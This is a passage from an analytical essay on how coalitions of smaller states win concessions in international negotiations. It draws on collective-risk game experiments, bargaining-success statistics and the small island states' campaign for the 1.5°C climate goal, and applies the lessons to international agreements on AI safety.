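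Gosnell and Tavoni's own experiment comes closer to a negotiation among unequal states. They divided 336 participants into groups. Some groups had two rich "countries" with £30 each and four poor ones with £10 each, while others had members with equal amounts, for comparison. Each country said what share of its money it wanted to keep. If the demands added up to no more than 60% of the group's total, every country kept what it had asked for. If not, the group tried again, and the limit fell by ten percentage points every two rounds, to 30%. A group that had not agreed after eight rounds kept only a tenth of its money.

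Any player could increase the amount the others had to contribute, but a rich country could increase it by more. A poor country that insisted on keeping its whole £10 instead of £6 left the others to contribute another £4, while a rich country that kept £30 instead of £18 left them to contribute another £12.

In some sessions, the poor, the rich, or both could first make a side deal that capped their own demands for the next two rounds. This is roughly what a coalition does when its members agree on a common position. *Bargaining in Climate Change Negotiations*, an earlier write-up of the experiment, concluded that such deals promote cooperation. The 2017 analysis found no conclusive evidence that they do. Nine of the ten groups with side deals among the poor eventually agreed, compared with twelve of the fourteen unequal groups without any side deals.

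The rich players' restraint was a much better predictor. Where the rich could make side deals, their average cap was 62% in groups that agreed within two rounds and 73% in the others. The poor players' caps did not differ significantly between these groups. For each additional poor country that kept its demand within the target in one round, rich countries raised their own demands by almost three percentage points in the next. The poor reacted to restraint by the rich in the same way. A coalition that concedes first in the hope that powerful states will follow may just give them room to ask for more.

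### Uncertainty about where the danger lies

All these players knew exactly what they had to achieve. Barrett and Dannenberg (2012), in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, tested what happens when players don't know this. They put 400 students into groups of ten and let each student buy up to 20 chips for the group, the first ten at €0.10 each and the rest at €1 each. Every chip paid each group member €0.05. If the group bought fewer than 150 chips, every member lost €15. Before buying, players proposed a group total and pledged an individual contribution, but neither was binding.

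When the players knew both the threshold and the loss, eight of ten groups avoided the catastrophe. When the loss could be anything from €10 to €20, all ten did. But when the threshold could be anywhere from 100 to 200 chips, no group reached safety, and the best one reduced the chance of catastrophe to 93%. Results were similar when both were uncertain. Players facing an unknown threshold proposed an average of 166 chips, compared with 152 among those who knew it, but bought only 77, compared with 151.

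The reason is that a chip is worth more to its buyer when the range of possible thresholds is narrower. Suppose a group is about to buy 200 chips. A player who withholds one €1 chip saves €0.95, because the chip would have returned €0.05 to that player. If the threshold is equally likely to be anywhere between 100 and 200, the missing chip raises the risk of catastrophe by one percentage point, which costs the player an expected €0.15. A selfish player will therefore withhold it, although the chip is worth €2 to the ten players together. If the threshold is equally likely to be anywhere between 145 and 155, withholding one chip from a total of 155 raises the risk by ten points and costs the player an expected €1.50, so it pays to contribute. The saving equals the expected loss when the range is 15/0.95, or about 15.8, chips wide.

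Barrett and Dannenberg (2014) tested this prediction in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*:

| Where the threshold could lie | Groups certain to avoid catastrophe | Players who kept their pledges |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly 150 | 8 of 10 | 98% |
| 145 to 155 | 4 of 10 | 80% |
| 140 to 160 | 0 of 10 | 55% |
| 135 to 165 | 0 of 10 | 46% |
| 100 to 200 | 0 of 10 | 18% |

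The first and last rows match the 2012 results, so they probably come from the same groups, but the rows between them are new. When the range widened from 10 chips to 20, no group succeeded. *Coordination under threshold uncertainty in a public goods game* finds that cooperation is even harder if players don't know how likely each possible threshold is.

### Why this matters for AI

Nobody can even put probabilities on the point at which AI becomes dangerous. The threshold might be an amount of computing power, a level of skill in biology or hacking, or a combination of several abilities. Governments haven't agreed on a line either. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) describes the Council of Europe's convention as the only binding international treaty on AI, and that convention contains no risk threshold for general-purpose models. The Future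 Society's *Serious AI Incident Prevention Preparedness Athens 2025 Report* (2026) describes experts still exploring how diplomats could establish measurable, enforceable red lines.

A government deciding whether to let a lab train a slightly more capable model is therefore much like the player with the €1 chip. The gain is clear, and the added risk from this one model looks small. The result could be different if the government thought the loss would be vast. In Barrett and Dannenberg's formula, the widest range of uncertainty under which selfish players have a reason to keep cooperating grows in proportion to the loss. With €150 at stake instead of €15, they would have a reason to do so even if the threshold could be anywhere between 100 and 200. But the AI debate is partly about whether there would be a catastrophe, which the experiments did not test, since even the smallest loss in the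 2012 game, €10, was more than the €6 that an equal share of the 150 chips would cost a player.

An agreed number might still help as a focal point, like the 1.5°C goal in climate talks. *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* reports that people cooperate more with an uncertain threshold than with none. Barrett and Dannenberg see more promise in changing the incentives directly. The Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer, restricted trade with countries that stayed out, so joining was in a country's interest as long as others joined too. An AI agreement with a similar penalty would not need everyone to agree on where the danger begins.

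### Experiments on AI races and negotiations

Some researchers now use AI models as players, which is inexpensive but gives only weak evidence of what governments such as Washington or Beijing would accept. Huynh and colleagues ran 3,950 collective-risk games with five models. Four of the five contributed roughly an equal share at every level of risk above zero, and four contributed even when there was no risk and contributing could only lose them money. Human players had reacted strongly to the level of risk. *Simulating AI Policy with Multi-Agent LLMs* (2026) found that AI agents playing separate actors forecast policy less well than a single prompt that covered all the actors.

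*Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes exercises in Germany, the Netherlands and France in which senior officials played cabinet members facing an AI crisis. The exercises were about how a government would respond to an emergency, which is different from getting another government to accept a rule.

Most of the bargaining evidence comes from students and other volunteers playing for small sums. Gosnell and Tavoni's participants took home an average of £16.80. They didn't answer to voters or companies, and they couldn't make side deals by offering aid or threatening tariffs, as governments do. The collective-risk game also lets every player contribute to the target. Uganda has no frontier AI lab to restrain, so it can't make up for an American or Chinese refusal to restrain theirs, however much it is willing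 to sacrifice.

Players in the collective-risk game gain from taking the risk only by saving money, whereas a lab state may profit from the risky activity itself. To study players who do profit from it, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, analysed the choices of 338 people paired as rival companies. In each round, a player chose safe development, which moved the company forward one step, or unsafe development, which moved it 1.5 steps and paid more. The race lasted at least five rounds, and the leader won a prize. But a winner who had made unsafe choices could suffer a setback and lose everything. The maximum probability of a setback was 10%, 60% or 90%.

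Unsafe choices were common even at 90%, and no rarer than at 60%. The rival's choices and position seemed to matter more. Players were more likely to choose unsafe development after their opponent had done so, and those who had fallen behind tended to take more risks than those ahead. Fernández Domingos and Han had not planned these comparisons in advance and do not treat them as proof of cause. If the pattern carries over to governments, the United States' willingness to accept a safety rule would depend more on what China was doing than on how large the danger was, and a coalition would do well to help each of them check on the other. The experiment can't show whether a coalition could manage this, because it had only two players, a setback hurt only the player who had taken the risk, and nobody represented a country that has no company in the race but suffers from the accident anyway.

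## Statistical studies of which states get what they ask for

Political scientists study how real governments fare by comparing many states or negotiations and looking for traits that go with success. The most relevant studies cover climate talks, farm trade and the UN Security Council.

### Measuring success

Researchers usually place each state's stated position on a numerical scale, place the outcome on the same scale and measure the distance between them. They then test which traits go with a short distance. Weiler (2012), in *Determinants of bargaining success in the climate change negotiations*, scored each country on each issue like this:

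success = 100 × (1 − distance from position to outcome ÷ largest possible distance)

On one issue, who should pay for adapting to climate change, 0 stood for voluntary private finance and 100 for mandatory payments of about $100 billion a year by industrialised countries. If the outcome had been 40, the largest possible distance from it would have been 60. A country that had asked for 70 would have been 30 away, half the largest distance, and would have scored 50.

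A high score doesn't prove influence. Suppose the talks were heading for an outcome of 20 until one state demanded 90 and pulled the result up to 50. That state would score only 20, while a state that had wanted 50 all along and did nothing would score 100. Weiler replies that a state is unlikely to be lucky on several issues at once. That addresses pure chance, but a state could still score high because its modest demands match what powerful states would have accepted anyway.

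Stated positions are also an imperfect guide to what governments want, since a delegation may exaggerate its demands to influence the others. Bailer and Weiler argue that positions in climate talks reflect structural, economic and domestic factors, so the same demand can mean different things from different governments. A state that loses in one forum may also receive something in another. Bolivia did badly in the climate talks, but Weiler notes that the UN General Assembly then recognised access to clean water as a human right, which Bolivia had long wanted.

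### What went with success in the climate talks

In 2009 and 2010, Weiler's team interviewed negotiators from 56 countries and the European Union, and an adviser to the least developed countries. Weiler compared their positions on eight issues with the Cancún Agreements, the UN climate deal of December 2010. The team spoke to only one delegate from most countries, so he checked the answers against written submissions where he could. The answers and submissions matched well on emission targets (a correlation of 0.92) and fairly well on finance (about 0.7).

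These are the estimates from his main model, each with the other traits held equal:

| Difference between two countries | Difference in success score |
|---|---|
| Economy ten times larger | about +9 |
| Highest instead of lowest vulnerability to climate change | +16 |
| One percentage point more of the world's emissions | −0.8 |
| Position ten points further from the average | −9 |
| Ten more delegates | about 0 |

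The results for economic size and extreme positions are the most secure. Those for vulnerability and emissions are weaker, and all the traits together explain only 14% of the variation in scores on single issues.

The vulnerability result is encouraging for weak states because bargaining theory suggests the opposite, that those with the most to lose get the worst terms. Weiler attributes it to the moral authority of badly threatened countries, which others find hard to ignore. But vulnerability only partly made up for being poor. His sample includes seven members of the Alliance of Small Island States, a negotiating group. Those seven average 29, compared with 47 for the whole sample, on a second measure of success that gives more weight to the issues a country talked about most.

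The penalty for extreme positions is partly arithmetic. If talks end in a compromise near the middle, any state that started far from the middle will also be far from the outcome, whether or not its demand helped. Arithmetic can't fully explain the penalty, though, because the outcome wasn't always near the middle. On rules for measuring, reporting and verifying emission cuts, 35 of the 47 delegations that answered ended up very far from what they had asked for, while China, Germany and Britain did well. Still, the estimate doesn't show that the small islands would have gained by asking for less.

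Delegations ranged from five people to 173, but their size made no visible difference to their success once Weiler controlled for the size of the economy. Larger delegations did seem to do better when he left economic size out, presumably because rich countries send more people. Threats and other hard tactics had no detectable effect. Softer tactics, such as exchanging concessions, were associated with better results only on issues that took up more than about 70% of a country's statements.

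On the weighted measure, the United States scored 15, less than half of Uganda's 34. It had taken some of the most extreme positions, and it scored zero on both finance issues because it preferred voluntary and market-based funding, while the agreed text had rich countries jointly promising to mobilise $100 billion a year by 2020. However, the promise did not bind any single country to pay a particular share, and Weiler expected the United States to provide only a small proportion of the money. The United States therefore kept control of its own conduct, but it scored low because the measure is based on wording. Similarly, if an AI declaration called for "mandatory testing" without saying who must test what, states that had opposed mandatory testing would appear to have lost even though the declaration did not bind them to do anything specific.

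Weiler also measured success at a single point in time. Genovese's *Capabilities or Strategy* uses positions from two periods of the climate talks, which makes it easier to tell a lasting advantage from a temporary one.

### Whether the small islands stayed united

None of Weiler's estimates tests whether belonging to a coalition helps. Betzold, Castro and Weiler (2012), in *AOSIS in the UNFCCC negotiations*, looked at a related question, which is whether the small-island alliance could hold together as the climate agenda grew. They coded 176 written submissions made by the alliance and its members from 1995 onwards, and counted how many references to each subject came from the group as a whole:

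| Share of references made on behalf of the group | 1995–2000 | 2001–2005 | 2006–2011 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adapting to climate change | 89% | 64% | 43% |
| Cutting emissions | 71% | 72% | 19% |

Betzold and colleagues found that when members sent in their own views on cutting emissions, they mostly repeated or strengthened the common position. The number of members doing so rose from four in the middle period to 23 in the last, but this doesn't necessarily mean the coalition was falling apart. The group wanted developed countries to cut emissions by at least 40% by 2020. Most members asked for the same, while the Maldives asked for 45%. Some members also proposed ideas that the group adopted later, such as Tuvalu's proposal for extending a levy that paid for adaptation. A Samoan delegate said the alliance let Tuvalu speak for itself "because people will listen more to Tuvalu than to us."

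But the alliance was divided over forests. Papua New Guinea, Guyana, Belize and others wanted to sell carbon credits for forests they left standing. Tuvalu, which consists of low-lying atolls, opposed the idea because it feared that cheap credits would weaken emissions cuts. The alliance never made a joint submission on the subject. Members also disagreed publicly about whether to build on the Copenhagen Accord of 2009, and one delegate said that some felt betrayed.

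Betzold and colleagues concluded that the alliance was still tightly coordinated, but they relied mainly on public documents, which don't show what members argued about in private. Still, the clearest split came where some members owned an asset that the new rules would make valuable. A coalition on AI that included both the Netherlands and Barbados would have the same weakness, since only the Netherlands sells chipmaking machines.

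Unity also helps states with only one or two delegates, because they can share the work of following dozens of meetings. Small delegations can also hire expertise. Tuvalu's chief negotiator was Ian Fry, an Australian-born former Greenpeace activist, and Betzold and colleagues attribute much of the country's activity to him. Counting delegates, as Weiler does, would not capture the effect of such expertise.

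None of this shows that unity wins concessions from powerful states. Wallbott and Hatsukano's *The Alliance of Small Island States*, a study of the later climate talks, found that the alliance had a lasting effect on the agenda but did not win the ambitious emission cuts and binding agreement it wanted most. Those cuts had to come from the large emitters, and the islands' unity gave these states no direct reason to make them.

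### Linking issues in trade talks

Tying issues together is one way to give a powerful government such a reason. Davis (2004), in *International Institutions and Issue Linkage*, tested this on farm trade, where governments have been especially reluctant to make concessions because farmers are well organised. She studied American attempts to open Japanese and European farm markets between 1970 and 1999, and found that Japan and Europe gave up more protection when a formal negotiation tied farming to industrial goods.

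An earlier version, *Linkage and Legalism in Institutions* (Davis, 2001), covers 156 negotiations with Japan and 114 with Europe, counting each product separately. Davis classified each outcome as no, minor or major liberalisation, and scored how strongly each negotiation linked farming to other sectors, from 0 to 3. Talks about beef alone scored 0. The Uruguay Round of 1986 to 1994 scored 3, because its results formed the all-or-nothing package that created the WTO. Her model also accounted for threats, legal rulings, economic growth and government budgets.

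| Change in the negotiation | Change in the chance of major liberalisation: Japan | Europe |
|---|---|---|
| Strong link to other sectors, instead of none | +70 points | +41 points |
| Ruling that the policy broke trade law | +66 points | no clear effect |
| Strongest American threat, instead of none | +38 points | no clear effect |

The explanation lies in Japan's domestic politics. When Japanese manufacturers could get what they wanted only if Japan also made concessions on farming, they had a reason to lobby against the farmers. Japan's export association endorsed the draft package in 1991, and the government later ended its ban on rice imports. By contrast, regional talks in 1998 covered many sectors but let each country choose which ones to liberalise. Japanese business stayed mostly silent, and Japan refused to open its market for fish.

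These effects are large, but they rest on less evidence than the figure of 270 cases suggests. About 47 of the cases, including most of those with the strongest link, came from the Uruguay Round. Products negotiated in the same package are not independent tests, and other unusual features of that round could explain part of the difference. Davis also graded how the talks were structured but did not record whether anyone offered a concession on cars in exchange for one on beef.

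Davis studied the United States, Japan and Europe, so her results don't show that weak states can create such links. An episode from 1990 suggests they might, though. Latin American countries walked out of a meeting in Brussels and refused to negotiate on anything until the large economies agreed to substantial farm reform. Davis counts this among the events that made the link credible. But the United States was pushing in the same direction, and a coalition on AI safety could not count on such support.

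Having more countries make a demand did not help in itself. In her main model for Japan, the chance of major liberalisation was 42 percentage points lower when several countries made the demand than when the United States acted alone. The effect almost vanishes in another version of the model, so this doesn't show that allies do harm. A safer conclusion is that the structure of the negotiation matters more than the number of countries making the demand. For AI, this suggests that common product standards would help most if they were negotiated in the same package as a safety rule, because American or Chinese companies that wanted the standards would then have a reason to lobby for both.

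### Money for votes

Powerful states can also use linkage against a coalition by offering its members aid in return for their votes. The UN Security Council is a good test because ten of its 15 seats rotate among countries serving two-year terms. Kuziemko and Werker (2006), in *How Much Is a Seat on the Security Council Worth?*, found that a country's aid from the United States rose by 59% when it joined the council, and its aid from the UN by 8%. The UN increase seemed to come mainly from the children's agency UNICEF, over which the United States has had considerable control.

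The timing of the aid makes it unlikely that a country received more simply because it had become more prominent. Mother Jones' *Foreign Aid Used to Manipulate U.N. Votes* (2006) points out that the aid fell back as soon as the country's term on the council ended, when the country was presumably still prominent. Marginal Revolution's *Bribery at the UN* (2006) reports that the increase was also larger in years when the council had important decisions to make, which Werker and his co-author identified by counting *New York Times* stories about the council.

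*UN Security Council membership* (2023) lists studies that found similar increases in aid from Japan and Germany. Later researchers have also looked at how members voted. *Buying Votes and International Organizations* used voting records from 1960 to 2015 and argued that the United States, to suit opinion at home, gives aid directly to countries that Americans like and rewards those they distrust through bodies such as the International Monetary Fund. *Strategies of a rising power* sums up this research as showing that Western donors reward members who vote more closely with the United States and its allies.

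It is harder to show that the money changes votes, because some of these governments would have voted with the United States anyway. But aid that depends on a government's voting record also works as a threat, since the government can lose it. The money may not benefit the country either. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith found that council members had slower economic growth and became less democratic during their terms, according to Good Authority.

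Such payments would matter most for an AI coalition in a body that decides by majority vote, such as the UN General Assembly. Under a consensus rule, the United States or China could block a decision by objecting, so they would have less need to pay. They might still pay a member to abandon the common position so that the coalition looks divided.

### How a coalition might use these results

Sending more delegates is unlikely to help states without frontier labs much. A few specialists who can draft treaty text and judge a lab's test results would probably help more, although this is based on Tuvalu's experience, not a statistical estimate.

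Deciding how much to ask for is harder. If the coalition demanded a cap on training new models, its position would be far from those of the United States and China, and Weiler's results suggest that it would also be far from the final agreement. But if it asked only for what those two already accept, it would get what it asked for without changing the agreement. The coalition could press for the cap while its members privately agree on a smaller rule they would all accept, such as incident reporting.

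The small islands' split over forests is another reason for members to agree early on how to share any money. They also need to know which members depend on American or Chinese aid. A government that could lose a large part of its health budget over one vote would be a poor choice to lead the coalition, unless its richer partners have agreed to replace the money.

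## Climate talks: how small islands won the 1.5°C goal

The best-known success of a coalition of weak states is probably the temperature goal in the Paris Agreement, the 2015 climate treaty. Nearly 200 countries agreed to try to limit global warming to 1.5°C above pre-industrial levels. The Alliance of Small Island States (AOSIS), whose members emit very little greenhouse gas, had been asking for this goal since 2008, though many governments thought it unrealistic in 2009.

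By then the alliance had already taken part in two rounds of treaty-making. It never got everything it asked for:

| Talks | What the islands wanted | What governments adopted |
|---|---|---|
| Rio, 1992 | Targets and dates for cutting rich countries' carbon dioxide | A framework convention that recognised the islands' needs but set no such targets |
| Kyoto, 1997 | Rich countries' carbon dioxide at least 20% below 1990 levels by 2005 | Rich countries' greenhouse gases about 5% below 1990 levels in 2008–2012 |
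| Copenhagen, 2009 | Warming well below 1.5°C | Warming below 2°C, with a study of 1.5°C by 2015 |
| Paris, 2015 | Warming well below 1.5°C | Warming well below 2°C, and "pursuing efforts" towards 1.5°C |

### The first tactics, 1990 to 1997

The alliance began at a climate conference in Geneva in 1990, according to the United Nations' *Bureau of the AOSIS*. Its founding chair, Robert Van Lierop, was an American civil rights lawyer who represented Vanuatu at the UN. He said in *The Carbon Brief Interview* (Gabbatiss, 2023) that larger countries had traditionally not listened much to small islands at the UN. The alliance has no charter, budget or secretariat (Bolon, 2018, *1.5 to Stay Alive*), so it was quick to set up. By early 1991 its members were presenting common positions at the first session of talks on a climate treaty.

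The small islands' group had no staff, so it needed outside lawyers. The John Merck Fund's *Foundation for International Environmental Law and Development* (1991) records an American foundation's grant in September 1991 to provide legal advice to small islands during the talks. Larger countries also helped the islands. Van Lierop credits India, Brazil and the African countries, along with rich countries such as Canada and Australia.

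The negotiations produced the UN Framework Convention on Climate Change (UNFCCC) in 1992. Ashe, Van Lierop and Cherian (1999), in *The role of the Alliance of Small Island States (AOSIS)*, count 10 of the alliance's 12 goals as achieved. One of the three was assessing work he had taken part in, and the count gives every goal the same weight. They also regretted that the convention set no definite targets for cutting carbon dioxide, which mattered more to the islands' survival than most of the goals the alliance achieved.

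The islands also obtained a guaranteed seat on the bureau, an 11-member committee that advises the president of the talks and helps to run them. Each of the UN's five regional groups has two members, and the eleventh member represents small islands. The UNFCCC's *Bureau of the COP, CMP, and CMA* describes the bureau as a body that manages process and is not a forum for political negotiations. A member can learn early how the president plans to run a meeting, but can't stop large states from settling matters in private. The islands still value the seat, and in April 2025 AOSIS (2025) asked for the same guarantee in the rules for the new treaty on the high seas.

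Their boldest early move was to draft a treaty themselves. The convention allowed its members to adopt a protocol, or additional treaty, if they had received the text at least six months before the meeting. In September 1994 Trinidad and Tobago submitted a complete draft on the alliance's behalf, and the secretariat circulated it a week before the six-month deadline for the members' first conference, in Berlin. The draft, printed in the UNFCCC's *Matters Relating to Commitments* (1994), contained the 20% cut, a review of the targets within five years, and rules on reporting. The Earth Negotiations Bulletin, which reports on UN environmental talks, traced the 20% figure to an older proposal, the Toronto target, and noted that the draft put no new duties on developing countries.

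Once a full text existed, other governments had to take a position on it. China and the oil exporters called a protocol premature, and the United States avoided the word "protocol". In Berlin, India brought together 72 developing countries behind its own proposal. Down To Earth, an Indian magazine, calls it a revision of the islands' draft and credits it with breaking a deadlock that the United States had created. The United States and Australia still refused to negotiate from the islands' draft. Angela Merkel, who presided over the conference, spent its last night carrying offers between delegations, and the ministers agreed to negotiate "a protocol or another legal instrument" over the next two years.

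The islands accepted this unhappily. Earth Negotiations Bulletin reports that none of their delegates had been present in the final phase, and that they thought the decision endorsed their draft in name only. The draft had helped to put binding targets on the agenda, but the target adopted in Kyoto was about a quarter of what the islands wanted and had a later deadline. The United States signed the Kyoto Protocol but never ratified it.

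### From 1.5°C to a review of 1.5°C

In 2008 the alliance was deciding whether to ask for a limit below 2°C, which many people treated as the threshold of dangerous warming. It commissioned the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research in Germany to study the effects of 2°C of warming. Webster reports in *A brief history of the 1.5C target* that, according to Tuvalu's former negotiator, the work made it clear that warming above 2°C would be disastrous for his country. Fletcher and Hare recall in *Why 1.5C matters* that the alliance first proposed a 1.5°C limit at the talks in Poznań, Poland. Fletcher was later St Lucia's environment minister, and Hare was his science adviser.

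The demand went far beyond what the United States would accept. Earlier in 2008, American diplomats had reportedly removed even the 2°C limit from a draft summit statement of the G8, a group of large economies, according to Carbon Brief's *Two degrees*.

The islands made 1.5°C a public cause before the Copenhagen conference of December 2009. The Maldives' cabinet staged an underwater meeting, and campaigners took up the slogan "1.5 to stay alive". Common Dreams (2015), an American news site sympathetic to the campaign, says that over 100 nations had backed the goal by the time Grenada's prime minister pleaded for it at the conference.

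The small islands still lost. China and India did not support the limit, and in one account that Webster cites, Chinese delegates argued in the final hours for removing it from the text. President Mohamed Nasheed of the Maldives replied, "How can you ask my country to go extinct?" President Obama pushed for an accord built around 2°C, and 141 countries later associated themselves with it. Some delegates blamed Tuvalu for splitting the developing countries.

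Scientific American's *Has the Original U.N. Climate Goal Been Forgotten?* reports that governments in Copenhagen also agreed to complete a study by 2015 comparing 2°C with 1.5°C. In Cancún in 2010, they promised to review whether to tighten the 2°C limit. The review probably seemed a modest concession to the islands, since it would not require anyone to cut emissions. But it kept the question open for five years, and its findings would come from a process that the large emitters had approved. Weiler measured success in 2010, when it would have been hard to see the review's full value.

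The alliance then used the review. Ourbak and Magnan (2017), in *The Paris Agreement and climate change negotiations*, credit the alliance with initiating the "structured expert dialogue", which brought scientists into the talks between 2013 and 2015. The resulting report, which drew on the views of about 70 experts, called 2°C "inadequate" as a safe limit and warned that this much warming would threaten the existence of some atoll nations. The islands could now cite a UN finding as well as their own fears. Climate Home, the news site Webster was writing for, reported that Saudi Arabia and India had "quashed" the study during the Paris conference, which suggests they also thought it mattered.

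In October 2015, the European Union still said it would back only a deal with a 2°C goal. But that month, negotiators in Bonn added 1.5°C to the draft agreement as a separate option, alongside "below 2°C" and "below 2 or 1.5°C".

### The High Ambition Coalition

Tony de Brum, foreign minister of the Marshall Islands, spent 2015 assembling a group that cut across the usual division between rich and poor countries. The group met informally on the sidelines of other meetings. King, a journalist at Climate Home, found two versions of how it started. Miguel Arias Cañete, the EU's climate commissioner, called it a European "masterplan" and said it began at a gathering in May. De Brum's negotiator said the minister had begun sounding out countries in July.

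On 6 December, midway through the Paris conference, ministers and envoys from the group had dinner with the chief American negotiator, Todd Stern. Stern named the group at a press conference the next day, according to *What's behind movement for 'high ambition' in Paris?*, and it became known as the High Ambition Coalition. The Green Times reported that de Brum wanted its members to act as a "mosquito fleet", visiting governments they had good relations with to "bite them in a nice way". The United States joined that week, then Brazil, and finally Canada and Australia. The Wilson Center's *Small Island States and the Paris Agreement* reports that the coalition grew from about 15 countries to over 100.

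Membership of the coalition was loose, however. De Brum himself said it was not a negotiating group. Pareti (2015) reported late in the conference that Pacific states had not formalised their membership. Ian Fry, Tuvalu's negotiator, had been at the dinner but told King on the last Saturday that Tuvalu was not part of the group.

The coalition let its members trade things they valued differently. The Marshall Islands wanted the 1.5°C goal, and they also wanted China and India to cut emissions, because the islands would flood if those two did nothing. The EU wanted five-year reviews of national pledges and common rules for checking them, which China and India were resisting. These rules were harder to dismiss as a demand by rich countries when a threatened island asked for them. Brazil was an especially useful addition because it normally negotiated alongside China, India and South Africa.

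American support also came with money and conditions. John Kerry, the secretary of state, announced $800 million in grants to help the poorest countries adapt. Burley, who followed the chair of the Least Developed Countries group for 36 hours during the conference, describes continuing disputes over finance, the legal force of the agreement and compensation for losses, on which the islands later had to compromise.

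Burley's account also shows how few resources these delegations had. The group represented 48 of the world's poorest countries, some of them also members of AOSIS. It had one printer, and negotiators sat on the floor to read the new draft when it came out. As in 1991, outsiders supplied much of the legal help, some of it free. The chair, Giza Gaspar-Martins of Angola, first suggested skipping a late session to save energy for the long nights ahead, but he attended, and it ran until one in the morning.

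The poorest countries and the islands also competed with each other. Both wanted the agreement to recognise their special circumstances, as did African and Latin American countries. Ourbak and Magnan report that, until the last hours of the talks, the islands resisted naming other regions as vulnerable, mainly to protect their preferential access to climate funds.

### What Article 2 says and who made it possible

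Climática's *1.5 and 2°C* quotes the full text of the goal, which commits countries to "holding" warming to "well below 2°C" and "pursuing efforts" to limit it to 1.5°C. RenewEconomy's *How 1.5 became the most important number at the Paris climate talks* reports that three options were left in the last days: a firm limit of 1.5°C, a firm limit of 2°C, and a middle option close to the final text.

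People still disagree about how strong this wording is. Fletcher and Hare call the 1.5°C limit legally binding and say that big emitters tried and failed to make it a mere aspiration. *A history of the 1.5°C target* (Cointe and Guillemot, 2023) describes it as an aspirational target. Each description is partly right, because the sentence is part of a treaty but requires only an effort, and it doesn't specify each country's share. The rest of the agreement doesn't set those shares either. Countries choose their own pledges, and the United States would not accept that rich countries "shall" make certain emission cuts, so the organisers changed the word to "should" in the closing hours. In the Wilson Center's essay, the law professor Maxine Burkett called the 1.5°C goal "almost entirely illusory" without a requirement to stop using carbon.

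The credit is difficult to divide because most of the accounts come from people who were involved. Cañete had a reason to credit Brussels, Fletcher helped lead part of the negotiation, and Ourbak had worked with low-lying countries for the French presidency of the conference. The islands had the support of over 100 countries when they lost in Copenhagen in 2009, and of 106, by Webster's count, when they got 1.5°C into the Paris text in 2015. So the number of supporters can hardly explain the different result.

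Several other things had changed. The experts had reported, the EU and the United States had shifted their positions, and the French hosts were sympathetic. The new agreement also let each country set its own pledge, so a government could accept a stricter global goal without promising to do more itself. The EU did this, and Cañete said after the conference that the EU would not consider changing its climate targets until 2020.

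The 1.5°C limit itself was the islands' achievement. They had funded the early science, proposed the limit and kept pressing for it after Copenhagen, when most governments would have been happy to forget it. In BusinessGreen's *EU Climate Commissioner*, Cañete lists the coalition's early aims as a long-term goal, five-year reviews, common rules on transparency and a fair deal on finance, but doesn't mention 1.5°C. De Brum's negotiator says the coalition made some developed countries more open to the idea.

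The coalition's powerful members were probably decisive in the last week. The 1.5°C goal was already in the October draft, but it could still have been dropped in the final bargaining, as had happened in Copenhagen. The World Economic Forum's *How the world got a climate deal* (2015) goes too far in saying that the goal had almost disappeared from serious discussion until the United States joined the coalition. American support left China and India more isolated, and Brazil's made it harder for them to present their objections as the view of the developing world.

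France's contribution was mainly procedural. Its diplomats received constant informal briefings on the coalition's strength, so they knew how ambitious a text they could risk. They also gave representatives of vulnerable countries important roles. Gambia's environment minister, for example, coordinated a working group with Britain's energy minister. These roles helped the islands more than their seat on the bureau did, because their allies were present in the negotiations while the text was still changing.

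### How the number affected emissions

The islands had changed the agenda and the wording, two of the four levels of influence. They also had some influence at the third level, because the Paris conference asked the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN's climate science body, for a special report on 1.5°C. Cointe and Guillemot stress how unusual it was that diplomats chose the number for political reasons before scientists worked out what it would mean.

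The report, published in 2018, confirmed the advantages of stopping at 1.5°C, according to the climate research project CONSTRAIN. It also gave a timetable for staying near that limit. The world would have to cut carbon dioxide emissions to about 45% below their 2010 level by 2030 and reach net zero around 2050, removing as much carbon dioxide as it still emitted. A voter or a judge can check a national plan against those dates much more easily than against a temperature in 2100.

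Many governments and companies then adopted net-zero targets. Fletcher and Hare trace several later goals to the 1.5°C limit, including tripling renewable energy and the EU's aim of cutting emissions by 90% by 2040. Fletcher and Hare both advocated the limit, and cheaper solar panels and electric cars would have encouraged some of these plans anyway. But the dates in many of them follow the 2018 report so closely that the limit must have had some effect on policy.

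The 1.5°C goal has not had enough effect. Fa'amatuainu's *Negotiating the survival threshold* notes that the pledges countries brought to Paris pointed to warming of at least 2.7°C by 2100. Global emissions were higher in 2024 than in 2015. Climate Analytics (2025), a research institute, reports that 2024 was the warmest year on record, with an average temperature more than 1.5°C above pre-industrial levels. The limit refers to warming over 20 to 30 years, so one such year does not breach it, but Fletcher and Hare expect the world to pass it by the early 2030s without urgent action. By November 2025, even the best scenarios showed warming peaking near 1.7°C, according to RNZ, New Zealand's public broadcaster. A month earlier, about 180 researchers and lawyers had met in Austria for the first international conference on "overshoot", in which the world exceeds the limit and later comes back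 below it, as Carbon Brief's *Experts* (2025) reported.

The islands won a norm when other governments accepted a standard by which anyone could judge them. To comply, those governments would have to change their behaviour enough to meet it, and compliance can be poor even when a norm is strong. One commentator in Drilled, a climate news outlet, says many countries and companies are distancing themselves from net zero now that they see how much work it takes. He adds that anyone who openly gives up on 1.5°C risks looking like a climate sceptic. So the norm still makes retreat embarrassing, but embarrassment is much easier to bear than closing a coal plant. Embarrassment also has little effect on a government that rejects the norm altogether. Ahuja's *AOSIS and the Politics of Climate Survival* contrasts the islands' persistence with the United States' more recent withdrawal from its climate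 commitments.

The rules for bringing the Paris Agreement into force had already exposed the problem. The agreement needed ratification by at least 55 countries that together produced at least 55% of the world's emissions. The islands helped reach the first threshold, and Fiji was the first country to ratify, but they could contribute almost nothing to the second because their emissions were so small.

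### What frontier AI lacks

A coalition on AI safety would start without two things that helped the islands, a single number and an established scientific body.

Global temperature is a single quantity that several institutions measure independently. A tonne of carbon dioxide has much the same effect on it whether it comes from Texas or Shanxi, so one limit covers every country. The islands could also explain in a sentence what half a degree meant for them.

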